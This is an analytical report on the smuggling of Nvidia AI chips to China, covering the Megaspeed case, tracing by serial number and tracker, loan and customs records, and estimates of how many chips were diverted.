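Teter also told the committee that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwells as a sign of smuggling. The committee calls this questionable. The tolerance is defensible for a single visit, because a site with thousands of GPUs will always have some away for repair. It would be less defensible if the same 50 serial numbers were missing again on the next visit. In any case, the shortfall in Nvidia's sales count was 1,000 times larger.

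### What happened when Megaspeed lost its data centre?

The Malaysian data centre that removed Megaspeed in April 2026 was probably run by Megaspeed's largest landlord, which has dropped the company as a tenant, according to Stanciuc. The main accounts of the case do not cover where the servers went. Megaspeed could have moved them to another of its sites, put them in storage, returned them to a lender or sold them.

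This is a weak point for any cloud company that rents its space. The landlord normally records who enters the building and what leaves the loading bay, but may not have a list of the servers' serial numbers. Once the servers have left, any earlier inspection of the building is out of date. An inspector could have checked Megaspeed's stock unusually well during the move by scanning each server as it left and again where it arrived, but there is no public sign that anyone did this.

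Putting Megaspeed on the Entity List will not help to find the chips either. Anything under US export rules now needs a licence to go to Megaspeed, and BIS will normally refuse. This should stop lawful new deliveries, but it may also reduce what Nvidia learns about the chips already delivered. Requests for replacement GPUs, which can reveal where the failed ones are, will now be rarer, although Nvidia told The Wall Street Journal that Commerce had let it keep sending Megaspeed spare parts after the ban.

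### When was it legal to rent the chips to Chinese companies?

Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, was one of Megaspeed's important customers and rented Nvidia chips at many of Megaspeed's Southeast Asian sites. Rented servers stay where they are, so this does not show that any chips were missing.

American rules generally allowed such rentals before 19 November 2026, unless the cloud company was Chinese-owned and had no licence for the chips. The New York Times noted that the arrangement could also be unlawful if the cloud company was acting on behalf of a Chinese one. BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier might need a licence if it knew a Chinese customer would use the chips to train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

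| Possible conduct | Would chips be missing from Southeast Asia? | Lawful without a licence before 19 November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A Singaporean company rents GPUs in Malaysia to an ordinary Chinese business | No | Generally yes |
| A company that is really run from China buys GPUs for a data centre in Malaysia | No | No |
| A cloud company sends its GPUs to China | Yes | No |

If the chips at the sites exactly matched the import records, that would clear Megaspeed of sending chips to China, but not of secretly being a Chinese company. To settle the second question, investigators would have to look at who made its decisions, who paid for the chips and who was entitled to the profits. Its customers' nationality is weaker evidence, since an independent Singaporean company could also specialise in Chinese clients.

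A cloud company's chips can all be accounted for even when it rents them to a Chinese company. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres had sold 32 Nvidia racks for about $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. The racks held about 2,300 Blackwell chips, and Indosat had a customer for them, a Shanghai AI company called INF Tech. The chips went to a data centre in Jakarta. An inspector with Aivres's list could have found every chip there, and INF Tech would still have been able to use them.

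People who want export controls to limit China's computing power see little difference between Chinese companies renting chips abroad and having them in China. Nvidia has argued that it is better for foreign clouds to use American chips than Chinese ones. In practice, a government can also stop a rental by ordering the data centre to disconnect the customer, while it cannot easily recover a chip from China. The new rule lets BIS control large rentals. A deal like INF Tech's, at about seven times the rule's threshold, would now need a licence.

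Rentals also leave records that could help investigators find missing hardware. Suppose a cloud company owns 136,000 GPUs and rents them out 60% of the time at $2 an hour each. It should bill its customers about $1.4 billion a year. If its accounts show far less, many of its chips were idle, rented out very cheaply or located elsewhere. These numbers are invented, but investigators with access to Megaspeed's bank records and Alibaba's bills could do the same calculation with real ones.

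### The dispute in Congress

One dispute is whether Nvidia interfered with the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed. *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the investigation suddenly halted when investigators were well into their work. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the same account. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) instead says Commerce paused because the Justice Department asked it to.

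After learning that Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer in 2025, Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, who referred him to enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an open investigation. This suggests those officials resisted, but it does not show what happened inside the department afterwards. It would help to know the date of the Justice Department's request, because if it came before Teter's call in late summer 2025, the call cannot have prompted it.

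House Democrats asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, for records on this by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what Commerce told Nvidia. If the letters contain a written warning from 2024, it would be harder for Nvidia to argue that it did not know. Prosecutors have also sent Nvidia subpoenas about Megaspeed and Supermicro, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*.

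A cloud company's chips can be accounted for only if someone matches sales records to the hardware in its data centers. Inspectors can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the seller's records, but an inspection shows only where the chips were that day, and they could be moved later. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows why this matters. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

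In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would continue to investigate. The two Republican chairmen who had questioned him in the House accused him of "willful blindness" and called for export-control legislation before the end of the year (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). That phrase is close to the legal test for knowledge, but Huang's poor recall in 2026 is weak evidence of what Nvidia's compliance staff knew in 2025. The staff's emails and customer files would be much better evidence.

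Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. Radar Digital reported on 2 December that Nvidia would make GPU tracking mandatory for some foreign customers.

If Megaspeed had used such a system from the start, Nvidia could have seen how many of Megaspeed's GPUs were running without having to rely on visits. The system would not have counted the switched-off GPUs in boxes in Johor, but if a GPU had still not reported months after delivery, Nvidia would have had good reason to ask where it was.

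## What has tracing individual servers and chips revealed?

Nobody has published the serial numbers that would settle where Megaspeed's chips went, but serial numbers have helped trace one rack of 72 Blackwell chips. In November 2026, Bloomberg found its serial numbers in Chinese documents and reported that the rack was in Shanghai. The rack's maker, Taiwan's Gigabyte Technology, looked up the numbers and said it had shipped the equipment to a customer in Malaysia.

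This appears to be the only public case in which a serial number from China has led back to a particular sale. In other cases, people have relied on labels, hidden trackers, or documents that give a model and a quantity.

| Case | What people compared | What they learned | Where the trail stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigabyte rack, 2026 | Serial numbers in Chinese documents and Gigabyte's records | Gigabyte sold the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 | At that customer |
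| Supermicro spot checks, 2024 | Labels at customers' sites and Supermicro's sales | Some customers had reportedly copied labels | At the site |
| Hidden trackers, reported in 2025 | A shipment's position and its declared destination | No results are public | Unknown |
| Chinese buyers, 2024 | Tender documents and US export rules | Local resellers had supplied restricted chips | At the resellers |
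| Dell servers in Russia, 2024 | Indian customs records | An Indian company had sent more than 1,000 servers to Russia | At the Russian importers |
| Shanghai loan filings, 2026 | Equipment used as security and its listed location | Up to 764 servers and modules, many of them at one site | At the borrowers |

### The rack in Shanghai

The Shanghai data centre has links to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). On 30 November, three days after Bloomberg's article, Gigabyte's spokesperson Vincent Liu said the company had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

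Gigabyte took only a weekend to find the sale once it had the serial numbers. It had held the sales record for about a year but had no reason to check it until journalists found the matching numbers. Gigabyte believes it sent the same customer further small shipments in the meantime. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) notes that serial numbers often help only after the fact.

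The match identifies the first buyer and the reported destination, but not how the rack got from one to the other. The customer may have sent the rack to China, or sold it to another company that did. The customer may also have been a front for a Chinese buyer from the start. Investigators could begin by asking the customer for proof that the rack arrived and, if the customer resold it, for the invoice.

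Malaysia's trade ministry may have useful records too. Anyone exporting such chips from Malaysia has needed a permit since July 2025, so if the rack left the country legally, the ministry should have an application on file. If it doesn't, whoever sent the rack probably broke Malaysian law as well as American law.

The match is still in some doubt. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), an AFP report from the same day, said Gigabyte was still investigating whether the rack was the one it had shipped. Both accounts could be right if Gigabyte had matched the numbers in the documents but had not had them checked against the rack. A document can list equipment that its author does not have, for example to get a bigger loan.

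Knowing how many serial numbers matched would help. An NVL72 rack contains 18 trays, each in effect a server with four GPUs, so a full list would have at least 90 serial numbers. A single match could be a copying error, but if all 90 match one rack in Gigabyte's assembly records, whoever wrote the documents almost certainly had access to that rack or to a list of its parts.

Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing that they will not divert servers. It also tells them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies, which was stricter than American law generally was at the time of the sale. Neither measure shows where a rack goes after delivery. Gigabyte said it would halt shipments if it found that the customer had broken their agreement, which suggests that it had not yet halted them. BIS's guidance is more cautious, advising sellers to hold back a sale until they can explain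 any warning sign. The Gigabyte serial numbers in documents from Shanghai are a very clear warning sign.

Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Shipping records from the trade-data company ImportGenius show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers that included a Gigabyte unit, AsiaOne reports. This makes it more plausible that the customer who received the rack was connected to Megaspeed, but that customer was in Malaysia, where Gigabyte has other customers. Gigabyte could clear this up by naming the customer to investigators. On 30 November it said that neither American officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it.

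The case also weakens Nvidia's argument that large, complex systems will fare badly if diverted. An NVL72 costs about $3 million, judging by the price Indosat paid for its racks. If the report is right, somebody in Shanghai thought installing one without Nvidia's help was worth the risk, though that doesn't show how well it runs.

### Copied serial numbers in Southeast Asia

Two years earlier, Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. According to a Reuters summary in The Edge Malaysia, *The Information* reported in December 2024 that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia to look into how its products had reached China over the previous year.

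Five people involved in smuggling Nvidia chips said they had so far escaped detection in Supermicro's inspections, ThePrint reported. The accounts of copied labels and of serial numbers altered in software come from the same article in *The Information*.

The five smugglers' statements do not show how often the checks failed, because smugglers who were caught would have been less likely to talk to a reporter. Supermicro and Dell do not appear to have published how many servers they looked for or how many were missing.

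TrendForce, a market research firm, attributes the account of copied numbers to a source close to Supermicro. If that is correct, someone close to the company knew about the copying, perhaps because an inspector had spotted it. The checks may therefore have caught some customers and missed others.

The weakness of labels was publicly known eight months before Supermicro's August 2025 audit of Company-1 and a year before the alleged relabelling for BIS's visit. By then, Supermicro and BIS had good reason to check more than the labels, at least on a few machines.

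### Who wants the number to be read?

The Gigabyte case and the spot checks both used serial numbers, but the person holding the hardware had opposite interests in each. A dishonest customer facing an inspection in Malaysia has a reason to fake a serial number, because it wants the inspector to find the right one. The owner of a smuggled rack in Shanghai would normally prefer to hide its number from outsiders.

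A serial number found at the destination is usually strong evidence of the first sale, but one seen at an inspection may show only that a label is there. The main exception is a borrower who invents equipment to get a loan, though even that borrower would need to get a list of real serial numbers from somewhere.

If Gigabyte visited its Malaysian customer and found a rack with the expected label, that would not clear the customer, because documents appear to place the same rack in Shanghai. Gigabyte would also have to compare the rack's GPU serial numbers with its assembly records. If only the label matched, the rack in Malaysia would probably be a substitute. If every number matched, then probably either the Shanghai documents are wrong or the rack has been returned to Malaysia.

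### Trackers in the boxes

Serial numbers can identify where a chip started and where it ended up. To learn the route in between, US authorities have secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips, and only in those already under investigation, according to The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which relays a Reuters report based on two people with direct knowledge.

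*US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) describes trackers placed in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. The shipments included Dell and Supermicro servers with chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD. American law enforcement has used location trackers this way for decades, though seldom for semiconductors, according to Fortune (2025).

People in the supply chain knew about the trackers but did not know who had installed them, or at what stage. The American Bazaar reported that they suspected BIS, possibly with help from the FBI or Homeland Security Investigations. This suggests that investigators did not inform everyone who handled the servers, which makes sense when one of those people might be a suspect.

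Unlike an invoice, a tracker can show, for example, that a server left its declared warehouse in Malaysia on a particular night. That could help investigators find the next warehouse and the people who work there. A tracker in the packaging would stop being useful once the server was repacked, and prosecutors allege that a logistics company repacked Company-1's servers. A tracker inside the server would stay with it, although the metal case could weaken the signal and the battery would eventually run out.

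A tracker that reaches Shenzhen does not show who knew it was going there. Prosecutors would still need messages, payments or a witness. They would also want the serial number of the server it travelled with, because a defence lawyer could otherwise argue that somebody had moved the tracker to another box.

Trackers are better for building a case than for discovering an unknown smuggler, because investigators choose shipments they already suspect. Investigators could find more of these smugglers by tracking a random sample of shipments to a high-risk country, but that would mean secretly tracking shipments to many honest customers, and companies might object if they found out. The Reuters report doesn't describe any random tracking, and prosecutors have not publicly credited a tracker with exposing any of the five American front-company schemes.

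### Could a broken chip lead back to its seller?

Repair requests would be a good way to find diverted hardware, because an owner who wants a GPU fixed has a reason to give its real serial number. The manufacturer would learn the number without inspecting anything.

Smugglers' customers are likely to make few such requests, because Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems and people in China can get repairs from others. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a computer-hardware outlet, found independent repair shops there that salvage components from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs.

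Salvage also makes the hardware harder to trace. If a technician moves a working processor from a dead board to another, the first board's label no longer leads to the processor. A repaired GPU may contain parts from two or three others, each with a different history.

When Nvidia does get a request, it could still ask for the serial number and location before deciding whether to help, and tell BIS if they do not match its sales records. It may already do this. A careful smuggler would not call, but a company that unknowingly bought a smuggled server might.

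No published account of the American, Taiwanese or Singaporean prosecutions describes a warranty claim or repair request that led investigators to a server in China. Serial numbers may have played a larger part in these investigations than the public record suggests. In the Houston case, investigators could have used the serial numbers under the SANDKYAN stickers to find the vendor in Massachusetts, but the government has not said whether they did.

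Prosecutors also have little need for serial numbers when they charge people with conspiracy. A message about sending servers to China can be enough to show a plan, whereas proving that a particular server arrived may require evidence from inside China. More serial numbers could appear in court if defendants dispute the quantities. This might happen at Liaw's trial, for example, since BIS and Supermicro both tried to check what Company-1 had.

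### Tracing through customs and tender documents

Researchers who have no serial numbers search customs databases for a server's model name, then look for companies that import it into one country and export it to another.

In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that Indian trade data showed Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, sending 1,111 Dell AI servers to Russia between April and August that year. The records were unusually clear, probably because India does not enforce American sanctions on Russia and the exporter had little reason to lie to Indian customs.

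Smugglers who supply China often have a reason to lie on export papers. A search for Nvidia servers would not have found the Houston ring's shipments, because the export papers described them as adapters. Customs databases are therefore best for finding diversion through countries where it is legal or where nobody checks. They are also better for tracking a company than an individual machine. If a trader imports 100 servers and exports 100 of the same model a month later, they are probably the same servers, but the trader could have kept the first batch and exported older stock.

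Investigators can also start with the buyer, because public institutions in China often announce what they want to buy and which bidder won. In April 2024, a Reuters investigation of these tender documents found that Chinese buyers had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in servers made by Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte. The buyers got these servers through local resellers after the United States tightened its rules in November 2023.

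Reuters could not establish whether the resellers had acquired the servers before the rules changed. A reseller with old stock could have sold it in China without anybody breaking the new rules. The server maker could probably have settled this with a serial number, by looking up when it built the machine and who first bought it. The tender documents recorded only the later sale. Gigabyte said at the time that it complied with Taiwanese law and international regulations.

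These documents seldom identify the last seller outside China. Customs officers need to know what the goods are and how much tax to charge, and a university needs to know whether a bid meets its specifications, so neither normally needs the names of earlier owners. American investigators most need the record of the transaction that brought the server into China, but for smuggled goods that record is likely to be false or missing.

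Cheap components are even harder to trace. Ukraine's National Agency for Corruption Prevention counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them American, according to Gerut. Ordinary microcontrollers generally have a part number and a batch code but no individual serial number, so the code on a part from a missile could match thousands of others. Ukrainian citizens have sued several American companies in Texas over their parts, and the companies argue that they did not make the sales. An AI server's serial number would at least show which company made the first sale and to whom.

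### Loans secured on servers

The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) relays a Reuters investigation of dozens of filings in a Chinese central-bank registry of equipment that companies use to secure loans and other financing.

Companies linked to Alice Huang had listed up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million, and another $31 million of networking equipment. Much of it was at the data centre where Bloomberg later reported the Gigabyte rack. One of the main borrowers was Century Litong, a cloud company and Nvidia partner with corporate links to Huang's sister and husband.

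| Filing | Equipment | Listed value or loan | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leases, May to December 2024 | Up to 512 servers | $200 million | Four of the five leases list the Shanghai data centre |
| Separate inventory | More than 10,000 ConnectX-7 network cards and 730 BlueField-3 units | Not given | The same data centre |
| Ping An Bank loan, April 2026 | 252 "AI computing modules" | $70 million | Not disclosed |

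The filings do not establish that any of the servers contained banned chips, or when and how they entered China. One filing gives a useful clue in its description of 128 servers with 1,024 graphics processors and a combined speed of 989 PFLOPs, or 989 quadrillion calculations a second. Each chip would therefore perform about 966 trillion calculations a second.

Nvidia's published speed for the H100, in a number format common in AI training, is 989 trillion operations per second. The filing's figure may be that speed multiplied by 1,000, rounded from 1,024 chips. The H20, which Nvidia could sell to China at the time, is less than a sixth as fast, so it does not fit. The H800 does fit, because it is as fast as the H100 in this format, although the links between chips are slower. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China until October 2023. The filing is therefore consistent with either smuggled H100s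 or H800s bought legally and financed a year later.

The filing values these servers at up to $450,000 each, at least 60% more than the $266,000 to $281,000 per server in the Atlanta and Los Angeles cases. Smuggling could explain the higher price, but so could the scarcity of H800s in China after the rules changed. The valuation might also include other equipment or be too high.

An eight-GPU server of this type usually has one ConnectX-7 network card for each GPU, so 10,000 cards would be enough for about 1,250 servers, more than twice the number in the five leases. The data centre may have held many servers that never appeared in the filings, but the cards also work with permitted chips, and they could have been spares or parts of ordinary computers.

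The Gigabyte rack cannot be one of the 512 servers, because Gigabyte shipped it about a year after the last of those leases. It could be part of the Ping An collateral, but the filing does not disclose where the modules are. The word "module" is also unclear, and could mean a tray from a rack, a board with eight GPUs or a whole server.

Lenders have good reason to record serial numbers, since a bank that wants to seize a server has to tell it apart from servers that belong to others. Loan and lease files in China may therefore contain many more serial numbers that Nvidia or a server maker could look up. Even a borrower that hides its servers from American investigators might give its bank a full list.

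For the newest chips, the model alone can show that a chip should not be in China. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* concerns a chip that Washington has not approved for sale to China, so there should be no legal stock of it there. The United States has licensed some H200s for China, so an investigator who finds one there now needs its serial number to tell whether it was part of a licensed sale.

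## How many chips have gone missing this way?

The serial numbers from Shanghai account for one rack of 72 chips. Most of the others have no such record, so every published total is an estimate. The main estimates suggest that smugglers brought 140,000 to 170,000 restricted AI chips into China in 2024 and 220,000 to 280,000 in 2025, but the true figures could be several times higher or lower. These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

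### Counting the sellers in China

The best-known estimate for 2024 is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled, with a median of about 140,000. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input.

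Most of the total comes from small vendors who buy through shell companies. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers advertising restricted Nvidia chips in China and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed there were between 38 and 150 such vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The low ends of both ranges give about 7,800 chips a year and the high ends give 1.8 million. The middle values on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors selling 1,560 chips a year each, or roughly 118,000 in all. Most of the uncertainty is in the sales per vendor, where the top of the range is almost 60 times the bottom.

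The model also allows for cloud companies that act as fronts. It assumes one to ten of them, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The paper puts the chance that smugglers were using this route as well as the first at only 20%, which may be too low if the suspicions about Megaspeed are right. But the paper also acknowledges that it concentrated on how smuggling could succeed, not on how it could fail, which would make the estimate too high.

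As a check, the paper surveyed three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to all the listings gives nearly 100,000 GPUs. This is weak support for the paper's estimate, because some listings were probably fake and several sellers may have advertised the same goods. The paper also cites Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's revenue as a sign of smuggling, but that share is based on where customers were billed, and the model doesn't use it.

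An earlier forecast by the same authors was much lower. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China in 2023, and put the chance of more than 12,500 in 2024 at 50%.

### Adding up sales contracts

In July 2025, the Financial Times estimated that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. Its reporters relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The sellers were in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces, and their stock included B200s, H100s and H200s, according to a repost of the article, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

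This figure requires fewer assumptions than a count of vendors, but it measures the value of sales inside China at black-market prices. Some of the chips could have entered the country before the three months began. The newspaper gave no error range.

### Working from both ends

The most detailed estimate so far, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. H100-equivalents measure computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines them as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by an H100's. By Epoch AI's figures, a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an A100 as about a third of one. The median estimate amounts to about 466,000 actual chips.

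Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways. The first starts from a list of public allegations, without the attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly nine-tenths of that computing power belongs to two cases, Supermicro's Company-1 and Megaspeed. The researchers then made three adjustments:

- They assumed that between half and all of Company-1's $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, and between none and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. The 50,000 is the gap between the 136,000 GPUs it imported and the 86,000 or so that Nvidia catalogued.
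- They took off about 20% for false or exaggerated reports.
- They divided the result by the share of smuggling that comes to light, with a median of 25%.

With middle values throughout, the first two steps leave about 153,000 H100-equivalents, and the third raises this to about 610,000. Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate has by far the largest effect on the estimate. The same 153,000 chips would imply a total of 1.5 million if only 10% of smuggling were detected, but 190,000 if 80% were. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%.

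The second calculation starts from the black market in China. Epoch AI took CNAS's vendor numbers for 2024, widened the range for 2025, and assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors. The median is 700,000. Epoch AI then averaged the two results, which produced a narrower range than either calculation. The narrower range makes the final estimate look a little more certain than it is, because both calculations rely on press reports and include some of the same deals.

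| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | Over $1 billion, or about 24,000 chips by Epoch AI's conversion | None given |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

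ChinaTalk's figure builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI borrowed from CNAS too, so their rough agreement is not three independent confirmations.

Trade statistics offer a more independent test. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At $280,000 a server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 91,000 GPUs. Smugglers have less reason to lie to Chinese customs than to Malaysian customs, because selling these chips is legal in China.

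Part of the gap has innocent explanations. Customs services often disagree about goods that travel through a third country, and the category may include ordinary servers. The comparison also misses anything that reached China by another route or under a false description.

At the other extreme, C4ADS counted only what it could find in documents. It identified 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought for $1.7 million over about six months. It also found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth about as much as one eight-GPU server. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

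### Why the sums in court do not make a total

On 17 November 2026, the Department of Justice said that prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations over "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". These are probably the Supermicro case and the five front-company cases, which name sixteen people. Hao Global itself would be the seventeenth defendant.

The four largest sums add up to about $3.1 billion, but they measure different things.

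| Case | Sum | What it measures | Amount that allegedly reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion | Everything Company-1 bought | "Most" of the servers, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks |
| EarthMade | Over $300 million | Servers sent to China | Over $300 million |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | $170 million | An order that failed | Nothing |
| Hao Global | $160 million | Exports and attempted exports | About $50 million |

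If "most" means just over half, the last column adds up to about $1.6 billion, half the headline total, and almost all of that amount is still only alleged.

Seizures also complicate the count. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers with AI chips, falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipment is evidence that smuggling continues, but its chips never reached a buyer.

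Cases can also overlap. The three months covered by the Financial Times' total include the weeks when Company-1 allegedly sent $510 million worth of servers to China. Supermicro's machines were popular on the black market, so some servers may be in both totals. In Singapore, Aperia was allegedly the first buyer of the 917 servers in the charges against Shi.

Some chips that reach China may be resold abroad. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong.

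### Turning $510 million into GPUs

If all of the $510 million was spent on eight-GPU servers, the estimated number of chips still depends a good deal on the price assumed per server.

| Price per server | Source of the price | Servers | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Epoch AI's conversion of $2.5 billion into 80,000 chips | 2,040 | 16,300 |
| $281,000 | EarthMade's order | 1,815 | 14,500 |
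| $400,000 | A smuggler's sale of 2,400 H100s for $120 million | 1,275 | 10,200 |

The last price is the least suitable because it is what a buyer in China paid a smuggler, while the $510 million is probably closer to what Company-1 paid Supermicro. About 15,000 GPUs is a reasonable central estimate. If half were B200s, as Epoch AI assumes for the whole case, all 15,000 together would have the computing power of about 26,000 H100s.

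### A small share of Nvidia's output, a large share of China's

In August 2025, Nvidia was producing about 72,000 accelerators a week in its newest racks alone. At that rate, 15,000 GPUs is a day and a half of production, and Epoch AI's figure of 280,000 chips for 2025 is about four weeks' worth. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to 2025 came to around 20 million H100-equivalents, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, so the smuggled 660,000 would be about 3% of the total. Smuggling on that scale could leave Nvidia's sales unaffected, since the smugglers' suppliers pay for the chips.

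Smuggled chips make up a much larger share of China's AI computing power than of the world's. Only about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips would account for roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025. They would have three times the computing power of all the H20s that China had legally imported, at a cost of almost $18 billion, before the April 2025 restriction.

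A comparison with the chips China was licensed to buy in 2026 is harder, because Nvidia's accounts describe the licensed H200s only as "small quantities". An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so China would have had to receive 480,000 of them to match Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would be worth about $14 billion. Lawful sales had hardly begun by November.

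### Is large-scale diversion plausible?

Nvidia long insisted that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Since Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers, the dispute has mainly been about the scale of the smuggling. The company still argues that smuggled systems are a bad purchase without its support. Its spokesperson told Gerut that diversion was "a recipe for failure" and that enforcement was "rigorous and effective".

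Lack of support does not seem to have deterred buyers. The 2,400 H100s sold for $50,000 each, about 40% more than the price per GPU in EarthMade's order. Lack of support is a bigger problem for a giant training cluster than for a company that wants a few dozen servers. The sale was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia. According to Grunewald and Fist, the broker temporarily housed the GPUs in rented space in a Malaysian data centre, and the GPUs went to China some weeks later.

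Nvidia has a stronger case if it says that the largest totals are unproven, since nobody has located hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist reply that nobody is well placed to look, because BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia and cannot investigate freely inside China. That explains why evidence might be missing, but it doesn't show how much smuggling there is. Epoch AI's tally of allegations comes to about 90,000 chips after discounting. The total could reach several hundred thousand only if most smuggling went unnoticed, which is likely but hard to quantify.

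### Which intermediary loses most?

Epoch AI's list gives a rough breakdown of the known allegations by the kind of buyer or seller involved.

| Where the chips allegedly left the declared route | Cases | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| A server maker's large customer, with insiders' help | Company-1 | About 80,000 |
| A cloud company | Megaspeed | Up to 50,000 |
| Singapore companies that posed as end users or leasing firms | Aperia, Li Ming | About 15,600 |
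| Individual smugglers in press reports | Five | About 9,300 |
| Small American companies | Hao Global, Janford, ALX | About 3,800 |

Large customers dominate the public record, but they are also easier to notice. One company that accounts for a twentieth of a server maker's revenue attracts auditors, while a hundred resellers with 500 chips each may not. Suppose that large customers as a group and small resellers as a group each divert 50,000 chips a year, and that investigators discover half of the large customers' chips but a tenth of the resellers'. The public record would show 25,000 chips diverted by large customers and 5,000 by resellers, although the losses were equal. American companies are also over-represented compared with foreign ones of the same size, because American investigators can search their offices and get their bank records.

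The order of the rows could easily change. EarthMade's alleged exports from 2023 and 2024 are missing from Epoch AI's list because the arrest came in October 2026, six months after publication. At $281,000 a server, they would add about 8,500 GPUs and more than triple the total in the bottom row. The list also has no row for authorised distributors. The Keelung indictment has since described one such case, involving 592 GPUs, which may have been discovered only by chance.

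Even complete totals would not show which kind of intermediary is the most careless. Supermicro sells many AI servers, so it could lose more than a small reseller while losing a smaller share of what it handles. To compare those shares, investigators would need to know each company's sales and check randomly chosen servers, including those sold to customers nobody suspects.

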